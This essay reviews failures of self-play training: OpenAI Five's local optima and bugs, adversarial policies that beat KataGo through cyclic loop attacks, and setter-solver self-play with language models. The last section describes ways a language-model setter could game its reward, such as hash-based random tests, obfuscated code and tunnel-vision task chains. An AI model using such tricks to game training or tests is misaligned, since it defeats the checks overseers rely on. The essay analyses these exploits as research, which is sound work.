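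Lane assignment directly addresses the problem of the joint plan, because a strong enough penalty makes the heroes leave the shared lane at the same time. They then practise alone in the other lanes, and the network learns the value of the resources there. The penalty ends partway through the game, so the heroes can also learn when regrouping is useful.

Later, however, Berner and colleagues compared training with and without lane assignment, found little benefit from it, and concluded that it might not have been necessary. They do not report whether the agents trained without lane assignment went through the one-lane stage. The habit may have been a plateau that agents would have got past without lane assignment, other changes to the system may have prevented it, or the comparison may have ended before it could appear.

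A change in discounting is one plausible reason. In 2018, OpenAI's agents began training with a reward half-life of 46 seconds, which makes gold collected ten minutes later worth about 1/8,000 as much as gold collected immediately. The later comparison runs had a default horizon of 180 seconds, equivalent to a half-life of about two minutes, which raises that fraction to about 1/28. With the shorter half-life, staying together could have earned the most discounted reward even though it reduced the total reward over a whole game.

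The habit would then belong to case (b) instead of case (a). Berner and colleagues do not say which discount rate they were using when they noticed it. If it was the one with the short horizon, lengthening the horizon would have been a more direct remedy than lane assignment.

OpenAI had another indication that longer training can replace a special reward. Its one-against-one agent had learned creep blocking (standing in front of one's own computer-controlled soldiers to delay them) with the help of a reward for doing it. A team member then left a two-against-two agent training without that reward while he went on vacation, and by the time he returned it had learned creep blocking. If the team had stopped the run earlier, it might have concluded that the reward was essential.

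A milder form of group fighting lasted much longer. Early in the main run, OpenAI Five prioritized large team fights over gathering resources, which led to quick wins or long defeats. For example, in private games against the professional Team Secret in August 2018, it won one in 17 minutes and lost two in 39 and 49 minutes. Later that month, it lost two games at The International, the main Dota 2 tournament, in 52 and 46 minutes.

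By the end of the run, the agents still relied heavily on group fights, but now avoided them and collected resources when they were behind. Professional players also use five-hero attacks, so the behaviour was not wrong in itself, and the agents had become better at choosing when to use it. This suggests that a habit can lose its harmful effects without disappearing, although the evidence is only players' impressions and a handful of matches.

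### Roshan and the problem of early failure

Berner and colleagues describe a simpler local optimum involving Roshan, a powerful neutral monster. Early in training, the agents were too weak to fight Roshan and learned to stay away, and they continued to stay away after they had become strong enough to fight it.

In the final list of rewards, every hero received 5 points when its team gained the Aegis, an item that Roshan drops and that brings its owner back to life once. Winning the game earned the same reward. If the Aegis reward was similar when the problem arose, killing Roshan would have been well rewarded, and the agents' avoidance is case (a), an abandoned option that they stopped trying before they were strong enough to benefit from it.

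To remedy this, OpenAI set Roshan's health in each training game to a random value between zero and full. If all values are equally likely, a team that can defeat Roshan only at a tenth of full health or less can win the fight in one game out of ten, whereas it would always fail at full health. As the team improves, it can win in more games. The agents could also observe Roshan's health, so they could learn to attack only when it was low enough.

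Randomising Roshan's health turns one large jump into many small steps. Lane assignment penalised heroes for staying where they were, whereas this change kept the usual reward for success and made success easier. Berner and colleagues do not report a comparison without the randomised health, so the agents might have returned to Roshan without it as chance visits became more successful.

Berner and colleagues report the same kind of early failure with new actions. The agent sometimes learned very quickly never to use a newly added action, so it missed the few situations where the action would have helped. It then also failed to learn, or forgot, the parts of the game that depended on using that action well.

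Buyback, which lets a dead hero pay gold to return immediately, shows how self-play can magnify such a problem. When the team first tried to transfer buyback decisions from a hand-written script to the policy, the policy made worse decisions than the script had. Because the same network controlled allies and enemies, everyone in the agent's games used buyback badly. The agent adapted its whole strategy to these games, and its overall skill fell significantly.

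Berner and colleagues thought the agent would probably recover, but only after repeating a large amount of training. They instead introduced the new control gradually, raising the share of training games that used it from none to all, and went back to a slower schedule whenever the agent's skill rating dropped. This kept most opponents and teammates competent while the policy learned the action. The buyback problem was a temporary loss of skill and was not proven to be a local optimum, but it shows that when copies of a policy play together, a mistake they share can change which actions are good for all of them.

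### Divine Rapier and the order of learning

The Divine Rapier is a strong but unusually risky weapon because it falls to the ground when its owner dies, and allies or enemies can then pick it up. OpenAI added it on 28 November 2018, almost five months into the main training run, and saw no harmful effect.

After that run ended, the team trained a new agent, called Rerun, from random parameters, with the final set of heroes, items and observations available from the start. This time, as the agents began using the Rapier, their reward per game fell, and so did their skill against reference opponents. Berner and colleagues describe a feedback loop that made the agents progressively worse. When they repeated the experiment with the item banned, the agents' skill kept improving.

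They suspect that the difference came from team spirit, which sets how much the heroes share rewards. In the main run, it had already reached 1 before the Rapier arrived, whereas Rerun began at 0.3. When team spirit is low, passing a valuable item from one hero to another can make each hero's reward swing widely. This makes it harder for the network to predict rewards, and PPO relies on those predictions.

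This explanation is only a hypothesis. Elsewhere, Berner and colleagues report that low team spirit reduces noise in early training, so the Rapier would have to be an exception. The main run's agent was also far more skilled when it first met the item, which may be why it coped. The team could have separated the two explanations by introducing the Rapier to a skilled agent with low team spirit and to a beginner with full team spirit.

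Of the three cases, (a) fits best. The main run produced an agent that beat the world champions with the Rapier in the game, so a policy that can handle the item exists. Rerun's reward and skill fell together, so the reward was not leading it towards bad play. But "local optimum" poorly describes an agent that is getting worse. A script decided what heroes bought, so the agents could not decline to buy the item. They had to learn to play around it, and training was moving them away from doing so.

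### A serious bug and a successful agent

A wrong reward does not always produce an exploit. In June 2018, OpenAI disclosed that the code behind its first Dota 2 victories over amateur teams had contained a bug that gave a large negative reward for reaching level 25, then the highest level in the game. Heroes become stronger as they gain levels, so the bug penalized something the designers wanted.

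This kind of error creates case (b), because the highest-scoring policy might be to keep heroes below level 25 even when that makes winning harder. OpenAI did not report any such behaviour, probably because the penalty seldom applied. Heroes normally reach level 25 only late in a long game, and the agents won all four games in OpenAI's internal event on 6 June 2018 in 15 to 32 minutes.

jsevillamol, in *jsevillamol's shortform*, a post on an online forum, cites the episode against the common idea that training will amplify any small mistake in a reward. The post also says that the example is hardly conclusive, and suggests distorting rewards deliberately to find out when behaviour breaks down. How often the agent meets the mistake would be an important variable in such an experiment. The boat-racing agent could collect its misplaced points again and again from early in the race, while a Dota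 2 agent could win most of its games without ever seeing the penalty.

OpenAI Five may have preferred quick wins even without the bug, although a short game avoids the penalty. The main run started after OpenAI had announced the fix, and its agents showed the same preference. If that run used the corrected code, the bug was not necessary for this style of play. OpenAI compared the faulty code with a corrected version, but the corrected version fixed several bugs, including rare crashes during training, so the comparison does not measure the effect of this bug alone.

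### Improvements that the reward barely registered

OpenAI Five played better with 128 of its parameters set to zero. These parameters were left over from an experiment in which OpenAI varied team spirit from game to game, using four possible values. It represented each value to the network with a list of 128 learned numbers. OpenAI soon gave up the experiment, but its surgery tools could not easily remove the numbers, so it left one list permanently connected to the network.

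From then on, these numbers carried no information about the game. Berner and colleagues explain that the numbers had the same effect as changing constants in the next layer of the network, so it could represent exactly the same policies without the numbers. Training had still adjusted them, and a team member replaced them with zeros while investigating a failed surgery.

Changing the numbers in random directions always made the agent worse. Only moving them towards zero helped, and Berner and colleagues do not know why. A rough calculation supports their view that the shaped reward changed too little for training to find the improvement. A win was worth 5 points and a loss −5, because the system subtracted the enemy's reward. Raising the win rate from 50% to 55% therefore adds 0.5 points per game before discounting, as much as a lead of about 83 units of gold. The learning algorithm would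 have had to detect this difference among the other rewards in a game.

This is closest to case (b), in a mild form. The shaped reward did not favour the weaker policy, but it gave the better one nearly the same score, so finding the better policy through more exploration would not help much. A reward for winning alone would distinguish the two policies. In a small test with all five heroes, agents trained only on wins and losses did come to beat a hand-written program consistently, but they learned much more slowly than agents trained with the shaped reward and seemed to play the opening less effectively.

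### Starting again from scratch

Rerun offers the strongest sign that OpenAI Five's long history limited it. The team trained Rerun for about two months in 2019. Its learning updates used 150 petaflop/s-days of computing, about a fifth of the main run's 770. (A petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations per second, sustained for a day.) Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five and was still improving when the team stopped it, whereas Berner and colleagues say that the original had levelled off at a lower skill level.

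Self-play produced large gains over many months of the main run. In April 2019, OpenAI reported that its current agent won 99.9% of its games against the version that had played at The International eight months earlier. The agent had also gone from losing to professionals to beating the world champions, so it had improved against human opponents as well as earlier versions of itself. Yet Rerun's result shows that much stronger policies were still possible when the main run ended.

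Rerun probably didn't win merely by finding a weakness in one opponent, because it trained against versions of itself and not against OpenAI Five. Ordinary variation between runs also seems too small to explain the result. On Berner and colleagues' rating scale, an 8.3-point difference means a win rate of about 80%, so Rerun's 98% win rate implies a gap of roughly 20 points. Four identical small runs differed by only about 2 points, but they covered just the early part of training, and differences could grow later.

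The original agent's history could have held it back in several ways. It had learned much of its play with fewer heroes, older rules and a smaller network, which the team enlarged from about 44 million to 157 million parameters in August 2018. It may have lost plasticity, or kept habits that suited an earlier version of the game. It also still contained parts of old designs, such as the 128 numbers and several observations that the surgery tools could not remove.

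The team's attempt to add more heroes supports the same conclusion. It spent several weeks training the existing agent with up to 25 heroes. With the new heroes, the agent reached about the 95th percentile of human players but did not improve fast enough to reach professional level before the match with the champions. In small runs from scratch, by contrast, Berner and colleagues found that using 80 heroes instead of 17 slowed early learning by only about 20%. Learning many heroes together may therefore be easier than adding some after the agent has mastered the others. But reaching professional level is a much harder test than early progress, and OpenAI also suggested that the network might have been too small or that the new heroes might have needed more time.

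Rerun is not a clean test of history, because the two runs differed in much more than their starting parameters:

- Rerun trained only on the final version of the game, which was also the version used for the comparison. The original had switched to that version in April 2019, less than three weeks before its training ended.
- Rerun benefited from ten months of lessons about code and settings. The team had changed the original's settings repeatedly, sometimes in a hurry before a tournament, and some of those changes had failed.
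- At times, the original reused each piece of experience up to 2.7 times on average, while Rerun used it about once. In small tests, using data two or three times could halve the speed of learning.
- The original's learning rate eventually fell to a fifth of Rerun's lowest value. A very low learning rate can itself produce a plateau, because each update hardly changes the policy.

A fairer experiment would train the original agent for another 150 petaflop/s-days in the final version of the game, with Rerun's code and schedule of settings, and compare it with a fresh agent. If the original agent still levelled off lower, its earlier training would be the likely cause. If it caught up, the earlier gap would more likely be due to the old settings or its lack of practice with the final version.

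OpenAI Five's final plateau most plausibly belongs to case (a). Berner and colleagues report Rerun's win rate against the original but not its shaped reward. Still, a team that wins 98% of its games will almost certainly also collect more reward for kills, gold and destroyed buildings. The better policy therefore earned more reward, yet the original run did not reach it. We don't know whether the original run was at a true local optimum or was improving too slowly to notice.

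### Few runs, few controls

The main Dota 2 result comes from one long run and one successor, and the hide-and-seek stages come from only three runs. When two single runs end differently, as they did with the Rapier, the difference may be due to chance. Repeating the runs would have been very expensive. Berner and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose many details of the system, including some large ones, for historical reasons or after preliminary tests, without full comparisons.

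The lack of controls matters most when judging the remedies. Lane assignment seemed to address an obvious problem, but the team tested it only later and found little benefit. They randomised Roshan's health for similar reasons, but there is no published test of that change. Success after a remedy is weak evidence that the remedy caused it, because the agents were also gaining experience and the engineers were changing other parts of the system. Later controlled tests did find that some measures, such as an entropy bonus, helped early training.

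The researchers also chose which failures to describe. Berner and colleagues put the Rapier and the 128 parameters in an appendix called "Bloopers", which collects odd and memorable incidents and is not a systematic count. An experienced player can easily notice a hero that never approaches Roshan, but a slightly poor choice that every copy makes may look like normal play. The Dota 2 team noticed the 128 parameters only because someone was investigating a different fault. Both projects also succeeded, and a team whose agents stayed stuck would have had less reason to publish a detailed account.

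We therefore cannot tell from these records how often self-play gets stuck, or what share of its failures falls into each case. The records are also limited by which opponents the developers thought to try. OpenAI acknowledged this when it opened OpenAI Five to the public after the championship match, partly to learn whether players could find a reliable way to beat it.

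## Attacks on finished agents

One way to look for weaknesses that training missed is to invite the public to play against the agent, as OpenAI did. Another is to freeze the agent, so that it stops learning, and train a new opponent only to beat it. Both test for case (c), in which a policy scores well only against the opponents it trained against.

A successful attack gives a lower bound on exploitability. Suppose a game has no draws, and a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. An attacker that plays each side equally often and wins a share w of its games scores 2w − 1 per game on average. A best response would score at least as much. So if an attacker wins 97% of its games, exploitability is at least 0.94, out of a maximum of 1.

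An attacker may have a high win rate against an agent because it has found a specific weakness or because it is a better player overall. To show that it has found a specific weakness, researchers look for a cycle in which the attacker beats the agent, the agent beats ordinary players, and ordinary players beat the attacker.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) reports such a cycle involving KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Earlier attacks of this kind had targeted simulated robots that performed below human level. A lack of skill could have explained the robots' weaknesses, but it can't explain KataGo's.

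In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. The Go program KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who will win, with a search through possible continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. KataGo learned by self-play, using more than 15,000 GPU-days (one GPU-day is a day's work by one graphics processor).

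The attacker had the same kind of network and search, but started from random parameters. Its training worked as follows:

1. The attacker plays against a frozen KataGo. When it searches ahead, it uses its own network for its own moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies.
2. It learns only from the positions in which it was its own turn to move, because the aim is to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.
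3. Once it wins often enough, it moves on to a stronger opponent. The first opponents are early versions of KataGo, whose developers had published its whole training history. Later ones are the newest version with more and more search.

The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its parameters.

Their first attacker was trained with 0.13% as much computing as KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It took a corner of the board and left a few stray stones in the much larger area that KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed, and the attacker ended the game by passing too. Under the scoring rules KataGo had trained with, it got no points for the larger area because of the stray stones, so it lost. KataGo could have won by playing on and capturing them. Passing lost the game under KataGo's own training reward, so this is not case (b).

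Wang and colleagues then added a rule to KataGo's code that forbids passing while a pass could still change the result. The first attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version. They trained a second attacker against it, using about 14% as much computing as KataGo's training, and this attacker found a different weakness. It lures KataGo into building a large group in the shape of a loop, surrounds the loop, and captures it. KataGo's network usually puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

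This cyclic attack also works when KataGo searches, and more search weakens it too slowly to be a practical defence. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, 82% of 50 games at a million visits, and 72% of 50 games at ten million. A later study put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits, whereas ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

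Despite these results, the attacker loses to amateurs. Its training rewarded only play that beats KataGo, not sound play in general, and most of what it does would fail against someone who notices the threat to the loop. Amateurs therefore beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs. This cycle is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the spinning top, where cycles occur only within a layer, because all three would have to share one very wide layer.

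### Whether people can use the attack

One objection to calling this a weakness is that the attacker needed a lot of computing power and access to KataGo's network. A commenter on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, an online post about the attack, suggested that anyone who could query a simulation of a chess champion millions of times might find a way to beat the champion too.

People can carry out the attack without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the attacker's game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. He beat KataGo and the program Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. Other players have since reproduced the attack against several of the best Go programs.

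The trained attacker transferred less well. It won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, though it was still predicting their replies with KataGo's network. These win rates don't give a useful bound on exploitability, because 2w − 1 is negative when the win rate w is below one half, but they are still evidence of a flaw. In the same online discussion, a member of the team calculated that a player who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked human would rank among the best 250 in the world, whereas the attacker loses to weak amateurs.

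### Defences and new attackers

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. According to the research team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, a KataGo network from May 2023, even without search, beat the original attacker in 94.1% of 2,000 games. But after about 1,155 more GPU-days of training against the new networks, the attacker won 47% of its games against the same network when that network searched with 4,096 visits.

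In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) attacked later versions of KataGo and tested two more defences. The first defence had nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo with 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network, in which each layer combines information only from neighbouring points, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained the new network from scratch by self-play and estimate that it reached the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits.

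New attackers beat every defence at some level of search:

| Defended program | New attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger loop | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
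| After nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI. The attackers received different amounts of training, so the table is not a ranking of the defences.

In the gift attack, KataGo gives up two stones in a position where it needs to capture one back. The rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves.

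The other attacks still use loops. For example, *Iterated adversarial training*, another page on the team's website, shows the separately trained attacker first inducing KataGo to form bamboo joints (pairs of stones with two empty points between them). These shapes are often efficient in normal play, but here they become part of a large loop. To a human, the variations are minor and about equally easy to defend against.

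Over the repeated rounds, each new version of KataGo usually beat all the earlier attackers when given at least 16 visits, because its training data still included games from every previous round. It failed against variants it had not yet trained on. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually cover all the variants, but finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them.

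KataGo has since moved to transformers. *Transformers are here*, a 2026 announcement by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports stronger play at almost the same speed and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. It gives no results against cyclic attacks. Tseng and colleagues' own transformer lost to such attacks, so the change of architecture alone is not enough reason to expect the new networks to withstand them.

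### Missing experience or a limit of the network

The cyclic weakness has two main explanations. One is that self-play settled into a part of the game where large loops hardly ever occur, so KataGo never learned to judge them. The other is that its network cannot easily represent the right way to judge them, however much it is trained.

David Wu, KataGo's creator, combined the two in the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. He suggested that the network counts a group's liberties by passing messages between neighbouring points, adding up the liberties from stone to stone. This works when the group branches like a tree. If the group forms a loop, the messages can keep circulating and count the same liberties repeatedly, so a group in danger looks safe. A correct method would have to track which stones it had already counted, which is harder to learn. Wu estimated that large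 loops that matter arise naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand, too few to make the correct method worth learning.

Wu had some evidence for this. In many of the misjudged positions, breaking the loop corrected the network's evaluation, even when the group inside remained surrounded. Within two months of adding loop positions to self-play, the network's predictions for many such positions had changed greatly. Wu said he was more than 70% confident in the general explanation, but didn't know whether a transformer would do better.

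The vision transformer's failure is evidence against convolution as the cause, although Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would succeed. They consider self-play a likely remaining cause, because an opponent with identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration and leave the network stuck in a "local equilibrium" with a faulty way of judging groups. As in the earlier example of region Y, neither copy gains by steering the game towards loops if both misjudge them in the same way.

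Missing experience explains only part of the weakness. KataGo has now trained on many loop positions and still loses to new variants, while human beginners quickly learn a defence that covers them all. The network seems to lack a rule that carries over to new shapes, although it can evidently represent the difference between some looped and unlooped positions. Wang and colleagues found a few internal signals that distinguished the two, and training on attack positions changed those signals in much the same way as breaking the loop did.

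Another commenter on the post argued that the two explanations could work together. A network that could not recognise loops in general might learn to defend against them in one corner, then forget that lesson while learning to defend against them in another. The nine-round experiment supports the first part of this idea, since the defences did not generalise, but not the second, since KataGo kept its earlier defences. After the transformer result, a commenter on the forum version of *Beyond the Board* withdrew an earlier suggestion that convolution was to blame. The commenter wrote that the newer attacks looked more like a horizon problem, in which the danger lies too many moves ahead for the network to detect.

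Training networks without self-play could help show whether the weakness comes from missing experience or from a limit of the network. A simple program can count liberties exactly, so researchers could use it to label millions of generated positions with loops of many shapes, then train fresh networks of both architectures on them. They would then test the networks on shapes that were not in the training data. If the networks passed, self-play's narrow data would be the likelier cause. If they failed despite the varied examples, the cause would lie in the architecture or in how such networks learn.

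KataGo's developers added these positions to self-play late in its training, and the nine-round experiment also began with a fully trained network. Loss of plasticity or previously learned behaviour could therefore have made the defences less effective than they would have been in a fresh network. A further run could test this by adding the same positions from the start.

### OpenAI Five against the public

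From 18 to 21 April 2019, anyone could play against OpenAI Five in an event called OpenAI Five Arena (OpenAI, 2019). OpenAI Five played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 human teams and won 99.4% of them, losing 42 games to 29 teams.

Human teams abandoned 3,140 of the 7,215 games that OpenAI Five won, and Berner and colleagues counted these as wins. Without them, it won 4,075 of 4,117 games (99.0%). Most of the abandoned games were probably going badly for the humans, so leaving them all out makes OpenAI Five look slightly weaker than it was. But some teams quit right after choosing heroes, before the main game began, and those games provide almost no evidence about how well it played.

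Neither percentage puts an upper bound on how exploitable OpenAI Five was. A win rate is an average over the opponents who played, whereas exploitability depends on the best possible opponent. If a thousand challengers played equally often, and one knew a strategy that always won while the rest always lost, the agent would still win 99.9% of its games. The teams in the Arena played only 2.3 games each on average, so most had little chance to find a weakness and practise using it.

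The losses were also unevenly spread. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team won 10 of the 42 games the bot lost, and three other teams won three in a row. According to GamesBeat, teams with at least one victory won 24% of their games. That figure is biased upwards because it leaves out equally good teams that happened not to win. Still, one team's ten wins suggest that it had either unusual skill or a strategy that worked repeatedly.

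Results against strong players can be misleading, as they were for OpenAI's earlier one-against-one agent. In August 2017, it beat the professional Sumail 6–0, and he called it unbeatable. At an event that month, players tried to beat it by any means in more than 1,000 games. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes three kinds of exploit that worked. In one, the player kept luring computer-controlled soldiers away as they appeared, until dozens were chasing the player around the map and the agent's tower eventually fell. Sumail is far stronger than most of the people who tried this, but he had played a more normal game.

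The best evidence that OpenAI Five was exploitable comes from its successor, Rerun, which beat it in more than 98% of games. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, OpenAI Five's exploitability was at least 0.96. That is as high as the bound for KataGo at 4,096 visits, even though humans hardly ever beat OpenAI Five. But Rerun was probably just a better player, so this result does not reveal a specific blind spot like KataGo's.

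### When the attacker is at fault

An attack can also fail because the attacker's training got stuck. In the nine-round experiment, the attackers from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the versions of KataGo they had trained against, which made those versions look more robust than they were. The attacker from the ninth round then beat all of those versions, even when they searched heavily. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had been caught in local minima.

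Using several kinds of attack reduces this risk. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches directly for varied situations in which an agent plays badly, without training an attacker. This is faster than training one, but a bad result in a chosen situation matters less if no opponent could bring that situation about. No finite number of failed searches can show that an agent has no further weaknesses in a game as large as Go or Dota 2.

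In games that are not zero-sum, an attack can succeed without finding any weakness in the agent it targets. If two agents share a score, an attacker can reduce it to zero by refusing to cooperate, and even a perfect partner could not prevent this. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports this result for ordinary attackers and therefore restricts attackers to rational play, so that a low score reflects a fault in the agent under test.

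Even when an attack exposes a real weakness, it doesn't show how training produced it. Wang and colleagues tried their cyclic attacker on older versions of KataGo. It also beat a version from about a quarter of the way through training, but did poorly against an even earlier one. An attacker that could beat that early version did poorly against the later ones. So KataGo's weaknesses changed as it learned, but finding out why would require training it again under different conditions.

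## Games in which one player sets the other's tasks

In asymmetric self-play, one player, the setter, writes tasks for the other, the solver. The setter earns reward when the tasks are about the right difficulty, and the solver earns reward for completing them. The tasks should then become harder as the solver improves, without people having to write them. But unlike an attacker playing KataGo, which has to win by the rules of Go, the setter can choose tasks that make the game worthless as training.

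### From mazes to language models

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea back to PowerPlay (2013), a single system that kept inventing tasks at the edge of its ability. In 2017, Sukhbaatar and colleagues divided the work between two agents, one that set tasks and one that tried to solve them.

In 2020, Dennis and colleagues introduced PAIRED, in which an adversary designs environments, such as mazes, for a learner. PAIRED rewards the adversary for regret, the amount by which a second agent outscores the learner in the same environment. Rewarding it simply for the learner's failures would favour mazes with no way out, but these produce no regret because both agents fail.

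Early setters chose from a small, fixed set of options, such as the size and layout of a grid. Since 2025, researchers have also used language models as setters. In Absolute Zero, one model both writes and solves programming tasks, while R-Zero trains a separate setter and solver from the same base model. A language model can write almost any program as a task, which gives it many more ways to exploit its reward.

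### The most profitable difficulty

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, trained one language model in both roles on real software. As the setter, it breaks a working program and removes the tests that would reveal the bug. As the solver, it sees the removed tests and tries to repair the program. If s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the setter's reward is

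- −1 if automatic checks reject the bug as invalid;
- −0.8 if s is 0 or 1;
- 1 − 1.8s otherwise.

The solver receives +1 if its repair passes all the tests and −1 if it does not.

The setter's reward is highest when s is just above zero. But the system estimates s from only eight attempts, so a very hard bug usually looks impossible. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the setter's expected reward works out as

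R(p) = 1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1−p)⁸.

The last term corrects for groups in which all eight attempts fail. This happens with probability (1−p)⁸, and the setter then receives −0.8 instead of the 1 given by the formula 1 − 1.8s. The slope of R is zero when (1−p)⁷ = 1/8, so p ≈ 0.26 and the expected reward is about 0.37. The curve bends downwards everywhere, so this is the only maximum. Wei and colleagues put the maximum at around p = 0.2.

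The setter therefore does best when the solver fails about three times in four, and the formula does not account for what the solver learns from the task. The solve rate that is best for the setter depends on the number of attempts but not on the size of the penalty for impossible bugs. With 64 attempts, it would be about 6%.

When 0 < s < 1, the setter's reward and the solver's average reward add up to 0.2s, so the game is nearly zero-sum. The setter can still reach an equilibrium in which the solver learns nothing, whereas in chess a zero-sum reward is a reason to expect more self-play to produce better play.

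### Two ways to make the game worthless

If the setter can write the tests, it can write one that passes with probability 0.26 whatever the program does. The setter then gets its best possible reward against any solver, and the solver gets the same average reward for every repair, so this is a Nash equilibrium. On average, learning doesn't push the solver in any direction, as in the two-action example when D, the advantage of the better action, is zero.

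Wei and colleagues show how a setter could get around a requirement that tests give the same result every time. The test computes a hash of the repaired program's text and uses it to decide whether the program passes. The same repair always gets the same result, but different repairs pass or fail as if by chance. A special case in the test lets the original program pass.

Wei and colleagues' system restores the original test files before grading, so the setter cannot simply rewrite them. But the setter also writes the script that runs the tests and the program that reads the results, and it could in principle put the same trick there. It could also make the software itself fail at random, then obfuscate all the code so that the solver cannot find the cause. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this last trick is not technically a dominant strategy (one that is best whatever the opponent does),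 because the solver could still make things worse, though its best reply would be to change nothing.

A setter with fewer options can use what Wei and colleagues call tunnel vision. It finds one kind of task whose difficulty it can adjust, such as multiplying long numbers, and makes the numbers longer as the solver improves. It could also chain tasks together. If the solver completes each task with probability 0.9, it solves a chain of 13 about 25% of the time. If the solver improves to 0.99, the setter needs a chain of about 135 to keep the same rate. The solver learns at first, but only about this kind of task, and it eventually stops improving.

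These arguments differ in strength. The reward formula determines the best solve rate, and the random test reaches that rate by construction. The obfuscation trick works only if the solver cannot understand the obfuscated code, and tunnel vision assumes that the solver cannot master the task at every length. Wei and colleagues present all of these exploits as theoretical possibilities, not as behaviour that appeared in training. They add that even a superintelligent setter might not devise them if it did not know its situation.

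After 150 training steps, the model had gained 10.4 and 7.8 percentage points on two benchmarks of real software problems, and it did better than a model trained on problems and tests from human sources. But removing the solve rate from the setter's reward, leaving only the validity checks, hardly changed the results. This may be partly because the measured solve rate is noisy. With eight attempts at a bug whose true solve rate is 26%, the measured rate typically varies by about 15 percentage points. If the setter barely learned to control difficulty, the run is weak evidence of what a setter would do after learning to maximise its reward.

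No other policy earns the setter more than these exploits do (case (b)), so more training makes them more likely. Wei and colleagues recommend basing the tasks on large amounts of varied real code and keeping the setter close to its original instructions, which means deliberately stopping short of full optimisation.

### Filtering the tasks or correcting the rewards

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested whether it helps more to filter the setter's tasks or to base the rewards on correct answers. They trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to write short Python programs and predict their output. The filter ran each program twice and admitted it only if it worked and gave the same output both times. They repeated the experiment in a small artificial language with 15 operators, in which every valid program has exactly one output.

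The solver was rewarded either for correctness or for agreement, which is the share of its 16 answers to a task that matched the answer being scored. The setter's reward was 1 minus the solver's success rate, where success meant matching either the program's real output or the output the setter claimed.

| Setter's reference answer | Solver's reward | Filter | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, small language |
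|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 14% | 53% |
| Real output | Correctness | On | 71% | 61% |
| Real output | Agreement | On | 67% | 63% |
| Setter's claim | Agreement | On | 67% | 60% |
| Real output | Correctness | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
| Setter's claim | Correctness | Off | 0.6% | 58% |
| Real output | Agreement | Off | 0.2% | 38% |
| Setter's claim | Agreement | Off | 0.7% | 18% |

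In Python, every run with the filter improved and every run without it collapsed. Under the agreement reward, the collapse happens because the learning algorithm reinforces answers that score above their group's average. If all 16 answers match, each scores 1, none is above average, and learning stops. If one answer differs, it scores 1/16 while the others score 15/16, so training suppresses it even if it is the only correct one. Without the filter, the solvers reached almost complete agreement on wrong answers within about 200 steps.

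A solver that gave the same answer to every task would still get the maximum agreement reward with the filter, so the filter does not remove this exploit. It seems to keep training outside the exploit's basin of attraction, at least during these runs, which lasted 700 steps or fewer.

The solvers rewarded for correctness failed differently. Without the filter, the setter wrote programs whose output depended on details such as the order in which Python happened to store items, so there was often no single right answer to learn. In the small language, where this cannot happen, these solvers stayed near their starting accuracy. Pu and colleagues conclude that the filter is enough for stability and that no reward they tested is enough without it.

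The conclusion about rewards is narrower than it sounds, because the experiment did not test a reward that discourages the setter from posing impossible tasks. All its setters were rewarded most for tasks that nobody solved, whereas Wei and colleagues' setter lost reward for them. The evidence from the small language is also weak. The 60% score with the filter counts as learning and the 58% score without it counts as no change, but the test had 150 problems, so the scores differ by three problems.

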